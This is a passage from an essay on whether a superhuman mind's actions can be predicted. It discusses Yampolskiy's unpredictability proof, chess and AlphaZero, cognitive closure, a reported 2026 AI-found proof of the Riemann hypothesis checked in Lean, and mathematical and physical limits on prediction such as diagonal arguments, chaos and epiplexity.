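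An observer is hard to keep fixed. ForecastBench has in effect used a fixed observer since 2024, and most of Good Judgment's complaints are about that. People age, learn and read the news, and even a panel that used only old software would pick up ideas from colleagues who used newer software. An AI model is easier to preserve, because engineers can store a copy and run it again years later. In 2030 they could give a model from 2026 the news up to 2030 and a new set of questions, and compare its score with its earlier one. The model would have no information about the intervening years beyond what they gave it, but the definition already requires them to state the observer's data, so they could supply the same amount of recent news each time.

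A stored model could serve as a control, although its horizon alone could not show whether people had lost their foresight. If its three-year forecasts were as good in 2030 as in 2026 while a human panel's had become much worse, the most likely explanation would be that the panel had changed. If both had become worse by a similar amount, the world would probably have become harder to predict.

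## Whether a weaker mind must fail to predict a stronger one

One argument for Vinge's wall doesn't rely on anyone's forecasting record. Yudkowsky, who set it out without endorsing it, used the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, to know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least as intelligent. People would therefore lose all foresight once such minds were shaping events.

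If this argument works, a prediction horizon can depend on reasoning capacity itself, not just on data or thinking time. A second superhuman mind with the same information as the people would then not face this horizon.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the argument into a proof by contradiction. He wants to show that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its goals. Line by line, the proof runs:

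1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Then that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

In chess, a weaker player cannot perfectly predict a stronger one. Suppose a beginner could always tell exactly where Deep Blue would move. The beginner could then make those moves in a game against Kasparov and play as well against him as Deep Blue would.

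The first line doesn't specify how many decisions the person can predict, and the contradiction arises only if they can predict all of them. The proof shows that everyone will get at least one decision wrong, which is much weaker than showing that they will get most of them wrong. Bobby Fischer opened nearly all his games as White by moving his king's pawn two squares, so anyone who had read about him could predict a world champion's first move. When a player in check has only one legal move, a child who knows the rules can predict it, whether the player is a human or a machine.

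A weaker chess player can predict most of a stronger player's moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who compares players' moves with those of chess programs to detect cheating, has found that the best humans choose the program's preferred move somewhat more than half the time. The programs still beat them easily, because a single bad move can lose a game.

The second line assumes that the prediction is detailed enough to act on. "The AI will find a drug for this disease" may be correct, but no one could manufacture the drug from that prediction alone. The prediction also has to come in time. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person with a copy of its instructions could predict its moves correctly by working through them by hand, but at one position a second they would need more than six years to repeat one second of the computer's work. A move on which Deep Blue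 spent three minutes would take them over a thousand years.

A weaker mind can also predict a stronger one if it has more time to think. A good club player who studies a chess position for an hour may correctly guess the move a grandmaster chooses after five seconds of thought, even though the grandmaster would beat the club player if they had equal time.

The third line is true only if being smart means nothing more than producing the right decisions. Someone with a second copy of a chess program can find out its next move by running the copy on the same position, as long as the program doesn't choose at random. This doesn't improve the owner's chess, although the owner and the copy together play as well as the program. Yampolskiy could reply that he meant people without such help, but then his conclusion applies only to unaided people, and he has in effect chosen a reference observer.

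A person can also match a stronger mind in one field without matching it in every field. Any careful adult can play perfect tic-tac-toe, and in many positions only one move avoids a loss. The adult can predict that a superintelligent opponent will make that move, even without being able to match it at physics.

Even in chess, the stronger player isn't always the better predictor, so the argument is wrong to treat prediction and performance as the same skill. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is worse at predicting the moves of ordinary human players than Maia, a much weaker program trained on human games. Predicting human moves requires knowing what mistakes people make, which doesn't help Stockfish find the best move.

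Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise increases in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. There are exceptions in chess, where a weaker player can predict a stronger one's forced move, and a beginner's blunders can surprise a grandmaster more than another grandmaster's good moves would. Yampolskiy also quotes an observation that an AI less competent than people could still be unpredictable to them if it looked for solutions where they don't.

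The proof thus establishes that a person can't match every decision of a more capable agent in every field, in time and without help. Yampolskiy writes that unpredictability in his sense doesn't rule out "better-than-random statistical analysis". Forecasts past a prediction horizon are no better than guesses, so the proof, even if correct, doesn't show that anyone has such a horizon.

### Predictable results of unpredictable moves

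The designers of Deep Blue didn't know which move it would make at each turn. Yampolskiy writes that they could predict only that it would try to win. Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have studied this situation, which they call Vingean uncertainty. People considering a sufficiently intelligent agent become less confident about its exact actions but more confident about the result.

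Chess ratings make this precise. In the Elo system, a player with a rating advantage of *d* points can expect to score

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point.

| Rating advantage | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

As the gap in strength between two players widens, the result becomes easier to predict, but the stronger player's moves remain hard to predict. Suppose an amateur faces a program rated 800 points higher and has a 50% chance of guessing each of its moves. If the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is about one in a trillion, yet the amateur can be almost sure of losing.

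A spectator can confidently predict the winner only when the gap in ability is large. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996 by 4 to 2 and won the second in 1997 by 3½ to 2½, so a spectator in 1997 had little reason to be confident about either the moves or the winner.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes the unpredictability of an intelligent agent from that of a random number generator, because the agent's surprising actions serve its goal. A weaker observer may be unable to tell the two apart from a single action. Deep Blue made a puzzling rook move near the end of its first game against Kasparov in 1997. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, later told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had made the program choose a move at random, while Kasparov's side had taken it as a sign of very deep calculation. Deep Blue lost that game. An observer can still judge a player's strength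 from the results of many games.

To predict the result, the observer has to know the agent's goal. In chess, the rules set the goal and limit what else can happen. Outside such games, Yampolskiy points out, there are infinitely many ways to reach any goal, and most have harmful side effects. People may also know the goal only vaguely, as in "make the world better". Someone could correctly predict that an AI would eliminate malaria without knowing what would happen to the mosquitoes, the forests or the local people.

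An observer may be able to predict some things about an agent even without knowing its goal. Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment in which people find a huge alien machine. If it contained superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity was for. Efficient use of energy helps with almost any goal, so an observer can expect it from almost any capable agent.

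### Predictions about life after the singularity

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread into space as a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if several superintelligences competed, economic reasoning should help us predict some of their behavior. Both predictions depend on what is useful for many goals, so we can make them without thinking as well as a superintelligence.

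Bostrom also thought that people might be able to predict much more from the agents' values. A superintelligence would have enough power to shape the world as it wished, and its creators could influence what it wished for. He therefore suggested listing the values that influential people were likely to hold when they built the first one. Each value would correspond to an end state that maximized whatever that value favored, and the world would probably move toward one of those states. A forecaster would then need to know about the superintelligence's human builders.

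Bostrom attached conditions to this claim. The builders might give the machine values they hadn't intended. Even if they gave it the right values, it might be hard to work out what arrangement of matter would best serve them. A forecaster who knew that a superintelligence wanted to maximize pleasure would still not know what it would build. The forecaster also wouldn't know what it was like to live in the resulting world, but Bostrom saw no reason why that ignorance should prevent useful predictions.

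The physicist Michael Nielsen, another commentator in Hanson's debate, asked instead what no machine could do. He considered a future predictable if people have reason to think some possibilities more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for instance, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence strongly favored Clinton. By that standard, ruling out some futures counts as prediction.

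Physics gives us a good reason to expect that even a superintelligence won't send a signal faster than light, because according to special relativity such a signal could also carry a message into the past. Nielsen added that people can discover new limits without new physics. In 1982, physicists used facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. He also mentioned a limit from computer science, which involves the problem of computing the output of a circuit so large that it is described by a short program for generating it. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case of this problem efficiently.

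Vinge once suggested that any goal people could state and objectively measure would be attainable after the singularity, but he accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain unattainable.

Nielsen's method is safest when someone has proved the limit. Researchers have assumed many other limits because nobody could get past them, and a stronger mind may find a way. In October 2026, a proof from an Anthropic model refuted two widely used assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems. Anyone who had used those assumptions to predict what future machines could do would have been wrong. The method also leaves most questions open. Nielsen wasn't sure it could reveal much about future politics or economies, which most people would like to know about.

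Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, argued that predicting a mind takes much less than understanding it. He accepted the common comparison that humans would be to superhuman minds as insects are to humans, but pointed out that insects predict humans fairly well at the level of detail that concerns them. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans for millennia without understanding anything about them.

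Finney's comparison is less comforting than he made it sound. Avoiding large animals doesn't help a butterfly when a farmer plows up the meadow. Insects can predict human behavior that resembles other things in their environment, but some of the behavior that affects them most does not. Similarly, a person might correctly predict that superhuman machines will want energy and still fail to foresee the project that destroys their town.

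### Goldfish, cognitive closure and universal explainers

Vinge's own comparison was about comprehension. In a 2008 interview with Orban, included in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said, "A goldfish could not understand what we are doing here this afternoon". He thought the difference between people and superhuman minds might be of the same kind.

The philosopher Colin McGinn had given this idea a general form in 1989. In his terms, a mind is *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never enable it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may be able to grasp what a rat can't, and a human may be able to grasp what a monkey can't. McGinn argued that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, but that this property is still real. Closure therefore depends on the observer, but what the observer can't grasp may exist independently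 of any mind.

In his 1998 comment, Hanson rejected the inference from goldfish to people, arguing that goldfish fail to understand humans because they can't think abstractly at all. Theories of language and computation distinguish sharply between systems that can express only a few kinds of claims and general systems that can express a huge range. Humans became general when they acquired language, and Hanson saw no higher level above that. He thought people could probably be taught even unfamiliar concepts of mind, since they had learned a great deal about quantum computers within a few years of taking them seriously. Groups can also manage things too complex for any of their members.

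Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition, and that he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and a superhuman mind might combine conscious thought not much deeper than a person's with extraordinarily good intuition. People could then follow its conscious thoughts without knowing where its best ideas came from, which is often true of other people's ideas too.

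The physicist David Deutsch went further than Hanson. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that any mind can understand. Another mind might be faster or have more memory, but people can make up the difference with computers. He argues that anyone who believes in things beyond all human understanding is claiming that the world is inexplicable, which he considers no better than appealing to the supernatural.

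That last step is the weakest. McGinn claims only that human minds can't form the concepts needed to explain consciousness, not that it has no explanation. A world can be fully explicable even if some of its inhabitants can't understand every explanation. The history of science gives Deutsch better support. People with much the same brains as Stone Age hunters have worked out the chemistry of stars and the structure of DNA, neither of which had anything to do with survival on the savanna. McGinn could answer that these are just the problems people were able to solve, so they are little evidence about the rest.

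### From computing to understanding

Sullivan had relied on a similar idea when he argued that people, as universal Turing machines, could understand any superhuman thought given time and data.

Nielsen objected that two machines able to compute the same things may need very different resources to do so. A quantum computer with a few hundred quantum bits might quickly do a computation that an ordinary computer could not do even with all the matter in the observable universe. If brains are ordinary computers in this sense, the laws of nature allow some thoughts that people could never follow step by step.

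Hanson asked whether this was the kind of incomprehension that mattered. Nielsen replied with an example that partly supports each side. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm would let a large quantum computer factor numbers far too big for ordinary machines to factor. It is believed that nobody can follow its operations in detail on a number that large, but Shor was still able to invent the algorithm and prove that it works. Nielsen compared this to thermodynamics, which lets people predict the behavior of a gas without following any of its molecules. He thought people needed similarly general principles for superintelligence.

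Shor's case shows that people can understand something without being able to compute it. They can also carry out a computation without understanding its result. The person who worked through Deep Blue's instructions by hand would arrive at its move after a thousand years and might still have no idea why it was good. With enough memory, a cheap programmable chip could run any program that a supercomputer can, without understanding anything. So even if Sullivan's premise about computation is true, it doesn't establish his conclusion about understanding. To understand a result, people need an explanation that is short enough to hold in mind and uses concepts they have or can learn. Experiments can help to show whether a given result has such an explanation.

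### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Lisa Schut and colleagues reported such an experiment in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became much stronger than any human at chess by learning only from games against itself. They wanted to find out whether it had discovered ideas that people didn't have and whether people could learn them.

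AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared lines of play that the program chose with lines it had examined and rejected, and treated any pattern in the numbers that separated the two as a candidate concept. They filtered the candidates for novelty by testing whether each one fitted AlphaZero's games better than the games of top human players. To filter for teachability, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of a concept and tested whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in other positions where the concept applied.

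In the final stage, four top grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied the moves and variations AlphaZero had chosen in those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles, although some improved much more than others.

Four people are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of the gain may have come from getting used to this type of puzzle. The teachability filter also removed concepts that even a weaker version of AlphaZero couldn't learn, which are the ones humans are least likely to be able to learn. The study therefore supports the claim that people can learn some of a superhuman system's concepts, but not that they can learn all of them.

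The result also bears on the Deep Blue argument. The correct answer to each puzzle was the move AlphaZero preferred, so by studying examples the grandmasters had become better at predicting a stronger player, even though they remained far weaker than AlphaZero.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A harder case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on November 20, 2026. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to the value given by a simple formula. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

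Alpöge knew the subject and had guided the work toward a combination of two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting. But he wrote in his announcement that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Mathematicians knew within a day that the proof was correct. As the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, they checked four things:

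- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
- Every step follows from earlier ones. Several separate checking programs confirmed this, and two of those programs come with their own proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

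People had to understand the statement and have good reason to trust the checkers, but nobody had to understand the proof. A checker only has to confirm that each small step follows the rules, which is far easier than finding the steps or seeing why they lead to the conclusion. A much weaker mind can therefore know that a stronger one is right.

Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and prominent user of Lean, as saying in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge did not publish a version in ordinary mathematical prose, which he said would be more than 250,000 pages long. He later called that figure a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

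The mathematician Michael Rubinstein began writing a guide for human readers with help from several AI systems, and by November 22 it had reached 265 pages. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright. His checks of the Lean code had all finished without errors.

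So far, this looks more like a shortage of time than cognitive closure. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, writes that the proof doesn't seem to have required any new type of mathematics, and he compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's deep search. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports one number theorist's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. People wrote all of that number theory, though few know all of it. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

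Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the proof's ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. If they succeed, the case will support Hanson and Deutsch. If they are still trying decades from now, McGinn's view will look stronger, though slow progress could never prove cognitive closure. Even if this proof takes only years to understand, AI could produce many others in that time, so people might be able to understand each result but never catch up with all of them.

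Some philosophers would not call the code a proof until then. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. They have a reasonable point about what mathematicians want from a proof. But the certification still establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so the disagreement is about whether to call the code a proof.

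Hardly anyone had foreseen the proof. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected someone to settle the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected it around 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many of them don't update their forecasts often, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. According to Zador, the mathematician Terence Tao said on a podcast about five weeks before the announcement that the problem was beyond current AI, and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

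Claude did no better, so this may not be a case of weaker minds failing to predict a stronger one. In an exchange Mowshowitz reproduces, someone asked Claude how likely such a proof was within a 40-day period. Claude answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. It may have been a weaker model than the one Alpöge used, but Mowshowitz thinks its biggest mistake was the ordinary one of not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

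## Limits on prediction that hold for every reasoner

People and Claude both failed to foresee the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a better forecaster might have foreseen it. If there were a point past which no possible forecaster could predict events, a singularity could be defined by failed prediction without naming an observer. Mathematicians have proved several limits that apply to every predictor, but working out what those limits rule out takes some care.

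### Prediction on a budget

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon objected to theories that treated people as if they had unlimited time, memory and information. He proposed studying *bounded rationality*, or reasoning within limits. For example, people often take the first option that is good enough, because finding the best one would take more effort than it is worth. Simon later compared rational behavior to scissors, with the task as one blade and the reasoner's ability to compute as the other, because explaining the behavior requires looking at both.

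The best possible prediction also depends on how much time the reasoner has to compute. Suppose somebody multiplies two 300-digit primes, publishes the product, and asks for the last digit of the smaller prime. The product contains all the evidence needed, so a reasoner with unlimited time could answer with certainty. The best forecast someone with a pencil and one minute can make is a 25 percent chance each for 1, 3, 7 and 9, the only digits in which a large prime can end.

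Prediction also depends on memory. Suppose a machine prints the same 1,000 random bits over and over. Anyone who can store 1,000 bits can predict the output perfectly once the machine starts to repeat. Someone who remembers only the last five bits will never do much better than guessing.

These horizons still depend on the observer's time and memory. To look for a limit that holds for every observer, we can ask what a predictor with unlimited time and memory would still get wrong.

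### The sequence that does the opposite

Suppose a predictor is a computer program that reads a sequence of bits and guesses the next one. However sophisticated the predictor is, as long as it always produces a guess eventually, another program can build a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. The second program starts with no bits, runs the predictor on the sequence so far, adds the opposite of the guess, and repeats this forever. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument.

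Consider a simple predictor, the majority rule, which guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie.

| Bits so far | Majority rule's guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The majority rule's opposing sequence is 101010…, which is easy to continue. An alternating rule, which guesses 1 first and then always the opposite of the last bit, predicts every bit of it correctly. But the alternating rule's opposing sequence is 000000…, which the majority rule predicts without error.

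A programmer could combine the two rules in a program that follows whichever has made fewer mistakes so far, and uses the majority rule when they are tied. This program quickly learns both sequences. But it also has an opposing sequence, which starts 11000111000 and keeps alternating between three ones and three zeros. The pattern is obvious to a person, but the program gets every bit wrong.

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg shows that giving probabilities instead of definite guesses doesn't help a predictor. The opposing program writes whichever bit the predictor assigned the lower probability, so the predictor does no better than random guessing.

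Producing such a sequence requires running the predictor or a copy of it. The weather doesn't do this, so the diagonal argument hardly limits weather forecasting. A rival trader with a stolen copy of a bank's forecasting software could do it, and so, in a sense, could a person who has just heard a forecast of their own behavior.

### Complex sequences need complex predictors

Legg also asks how complex a powerful predictor has to be. He measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if nobody can tell when it has made its last one.

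A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. A million random bits followed by endless zeros has a complexity of about a million bits, but a program that always guesses 0 learns it. No simple predictor, however, can learn *every* sequence up to a high level of complexity. By the diagonal argument, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor fails to learn by running the predictor and reversing its guesses. If the predictor is 10,000 bits long and the instruction to reverse its guesses takes 200 bits, that sequence has a complexity of at most 10,200 bits. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must therefore be about *n* bits long. Legg proves that slightly more than *n* bits is enough.

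No computer program can be both as simple and as general as the best theory of prediction. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a method that uses all the programs that could have generated the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Its description is very short and it learns every computable sequence, meaning any sequence a program can generate, but no computer can carry it out.

Legg also shows that nobody can prove that a very powerful predictor works. Suppose mathematicians could prove from their usual axioms that a certain predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one like this, and print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts Legg's earlier result that its shortest description must be about a million bits long. So no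 such proof can exist. He estimates that for reasonable axioms, these proofs become impossible at a complexity of around 1,000 bits.

Mathematicians could check Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding it, but for a predictor like this there would be no proof to check. A more intelligent mind using the same axioms would have no proof either. It could adopt stronger axioms, but these would have their own limit. Legg concludes that, past some point, people will have to develop general predictors mainly by experiment.

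These results are less restrictive in practice than they sound, because sequences that only a complex predictor can learn are extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence whose *n*th bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, which surely includes anything a real machine will ever print. The predictor tries all programs up to a certain length and uses one that fits the data, but it needs more than 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the 101st bit. For sequences that people might encounter, computing time is therefore a harder limit than the predictor's complexity.

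### The order of "every" and "some"

The diagonal argument mentions no particular observer, so it might seem to supply a horizon for everybody. Whether it does depends on the order of two words:

- *Every* predictor fails on *some* sequence.
- *Some* sequence makes *every* predictor fail.

The diagonal argument proves only that every predictor fails on some sequence, which may be a different sequence for each predictor. In the same way, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

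In the table below, a predictor fails on a sequence if it never stops making mistakes.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence | True, by the diagonal argument |
| Some computable sequence makes every computable predictor fail | False |
| For any length *n*, some computable sequence makes every predictor shorter than *n* fail | True, as Legg proved |
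| Some uncomputable sequence makes every computable predictor fail | True |

The second claim is false because anyone who has the program that generates a sequence can use it to predict the sequence perfectly. Defining a singularity without naming an observer would require a claim of the same form, that there is a date past which every predictor fails. The diagonal argument doesn't show this, even for a single predictor, since a predictor might run for centuries without encountering its opposing sequence.

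The third claim comes closest to Vinge's wall, because it shows that a whole class of predictors can fail on the same sequence. For example, the majority and alternating rules are each right only about a third of the time on the sequence 11000111000…, which is worse than guessing. Legg uses the same method for all predictors below a certain length. He builds a program that follows whichever of them has made the fewest mistakes, and then builds the opposing sequence to that program. If human minds are equivalent to programs of limited length, there are patterns that no human could learn to predict. But a longer program could learn them, so this wall exists only for a stated class of reasoners.

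The halting sequence is an example of the fourth claim. It has one entry for each computer program, in order: 1 if the program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can compute it. No computable predictor can learn it either, because a predictor that had stopped making mistakes could generate the rest of the sequence. This single sequence is therefore beyond every computable predictor, but no machine could produce it either. Whatever an AI does on an ordinary computer is computable from its program and its inputs, so at least one predictor, a copy of the AI with the same inputs, would predict all its actions correctly.

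The inputs might be truly random, though. According to standard quantum physics, nobody can predict which of two identical radioactive atoms will decay first, however intelligent they are. But this limit doesn't change over time, so it doesn't single out a date for a singularity. The total is also still easy to predict. Out of a million such atoms, the number that decay within one half-life will usually be within a thousand of 500,000.

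### More time and no shortcuts

In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used a diagonal argument to prove that computers can solve more problems when given enough extra time, a result called the *time hierarchy theorem*. For example, a program can answer some kinds of yes-or-no question in about *n*³ steps, where *n* is the question's length in symbols, but no program can reliably answer them in *n*² steps. For questions of 1,000 symbols, *n*³ is a billion steps and *n*² is a million.

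In the proof, the slower program receives the text of another program, simulates that program running on its own text, and gives the opposite answer. It has enough time to finish simulating any program that takes only *n*² steps. Each of those faster programs therefore gives a different answer from the slower one when the input is the faster program's own text.

This theorem supports the idea that horizons can depend on reasoning capacity. However clever it is, a reasoner with the smaller budget cannot answer all the questions that one with the larger budget can. As before, every budget leaves some questions out of reach, but a larger budget is enough to answer them. The theorem also guarantees only that a program with too little time makes some mistakes, not that it does badly on most questions.

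In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram developed a related claim about natural processes. He argued that many systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. His best-known example is rule 30, which acts on a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell becomes black if its left neighbor was black and both the cell and its right neighbor were white, or if its left neighbor was white and at least one of the other two was black. The rule is simple, but the pattern soon looks random. Wolfram relied on experiments to argue that rule 30 has no shortcut. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some computations have no large shortcut, but it doesn't show that rule 30 is one of them.

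A fast enough observer can predict a process even if it has no shortcut. A computer that calculates rule 30 a thousand times faster than a screen displays it can calculate each row before it appears. How far ahead an observer can predict therefore depends on its speed relative to the process. If the process is irreducible, the outsiders in Hutter's scenario could keep up with faster minds by using faster computers, but not by finding a shortcut.

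### Limits set by the world

Some systems limit prediction in a way that computing power hardly affects. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. If two copies of the system start almost identically, the gap between them after time *t* is about

initial error × e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how quickly errors grow. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches whatever size the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for that time gives the horizon:

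T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely extends the prediction horizon by only ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, however clever the predictor is.

The Solar System is chaotic, but forecast errors grow very slowly, with 1/λ about five million years. Suppose a forecast of the Earth's position is useless once it is wrong by 150 million kilometers, the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

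| Error in the Earth's position today | Approximate horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 meters | 115 million years |
| 15 millimeters | 150 million years |
| 15 micrometers | 184 million years |
| 15 nanometers | 219 million years |

The last measurement is a billion times finer than the first, but the horizon it gives is less than twice as long. A superintelligence could build better instruments and get more out of their readings, but it could not change λ without changing the Solar System. The horizon still depends on the observer, but very different observers have similar horizons, so it matters much less which observer a definition names.

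Weather may be even harder to predict. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small disturbances in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in measurement adds less foresight than the one before. If the first improvement added four days and each later one added half as much as the one before, no number of improvements would add more than eight days. Lorenz estimated that the limit was between two and three weeks. If he was right, weather has a universal horizon, a single lead time at which every forecaster with imperfect measurements fails.

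However, this limit is a lead time, not a fixed date. Meteorologists take new measurements every day, so their forecast horizon keeps moving forward, as it would in Hanson's fog.

Chaos would set the same prediction horizon for everyone only if errors grew faster and faster as a certain date approached. Suppose the error growth rate λ is always 3 divided by the number of years left until year 20. An error made in year 0 is then 8 times as large when half the time is left, and 1,000 times as large when a tenth is left. A forecaster in year 0 who can tolerate a thousandfold growth in error can predict as far as year 18. Someone whose measurements are 1,000 times finer can predict to year 19.8, and another thousandfold improvement extends this only to year 19.98. Nobody with imperfect measurements can predict past year 20. The acceleration of events would set this date, so it would also mark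 a singularity in the sense of an event in the world. Physical limits would presumably stop the acceleration first, as with other kinds of growth that reach infinity on a definite date.

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, used limits on prediction to criticize Bostrom's account of superintelligence. He argued that uncertainty builds up as forecasters look further ahead, and that past a certain point more computing power no longer helps. Since intelligent decisions depend on predictions, he concluded that intelligence must have a limit. He compared this to machine tools, which people used to make increasingly precise tools. These became far more precise than any human hand, but never infinitely precise. He expected the singularity to level off too, probably a long way above human intelligence, and doubted that the results would be unimaginable.

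Lawrence is right that intelligence can't remove this sort of uncertainty. But limits on prediction restrict what an agent can achieve less than he suggests, because an agent can often correct its course instead of forecasting. A pilot can't predict the next gust of wind but can still land the plane by responding to each gust. Other achievements hardly depend on forecasting. Alpöge and Claude, for instance, did not need to predict any chaotic system to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

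### How much the same data can tell different observers

The standard theory of information, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, doesn't account for how much computation it takes to extract information. In Shannon's theory, an encrypted message that reveals whether an army will attack at dawn or dusk contains that information even for someone who can't decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that takes the observer's abilities into account.

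*V-information* is defined relative to a set V of prediction methods that the observer can use. It is how much the data reduce the average surprise of the best method in V. A method's surprise is the logarithm, to base 2, of 1 divided by the probability it gave to what happened. If dawn and dusk are equally likely, someone with no message has a surprise of one bit. For an observer who can use every possible method, the encrypted message reduces this to zero, so it contains one bit of V-information, the same as Shannon's figure. For an observer who can't break the code, it contains none. If somebody decrypts the message, the same observer can read the answer and gains the full bit. Computation has therefore created usable information, which is impossible in Shannon's theory.

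*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes V-information as an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". It works like a definition with a reference observer, because V specifies what the observer can do. However, V-information doesn't limit the time it takes to find the best method in V. It also doesn't distinguish how much there is for an observer to learn from how much stays unpredictable.

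Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure both parts. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the one with the smallest value of

length of the program + average surprise

The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures how much structure an observer with that time limit can extract. The average surprise is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how much still looks random to that observer.

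Pseudorandom generators, which encryption software uses, are an extreme case. A generator can stretch a secret 128-bit key into a million bits that look random. By Shannon's measure, the million bits contain only 128 bits of information, because the key determines all of them. Someone with the key can predict every bit. Finzi and colleagues show that for an observer without the key and with a realistic amount of time, a secure generator's output has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity, so that observer can do little better than guess.

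They also trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps under different rules. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, but made no progress on Wolfram's rule 30. On rule 54, which produces shapes that move and collide, they kept improving with more computing power. By these measures, rule 15's output had little randomness or structure, rule 30's was almost purely random, and rule 54's had a lot of structure.

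But more computing power doesn't always reveal more structure. In another experiment with rule 54, models with limited computing power apparently had to learn how the various shapes behave, and the measured epiplexity rose as their power increased. Past a certain threshold, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the epiplexity fell abruptly. This model had probably learned the simple rule itself, so it could calculate the result without learning how the shapes behave. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data, where they think more computing power will usually reveal more structure.

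### A limit that fell in October 2026

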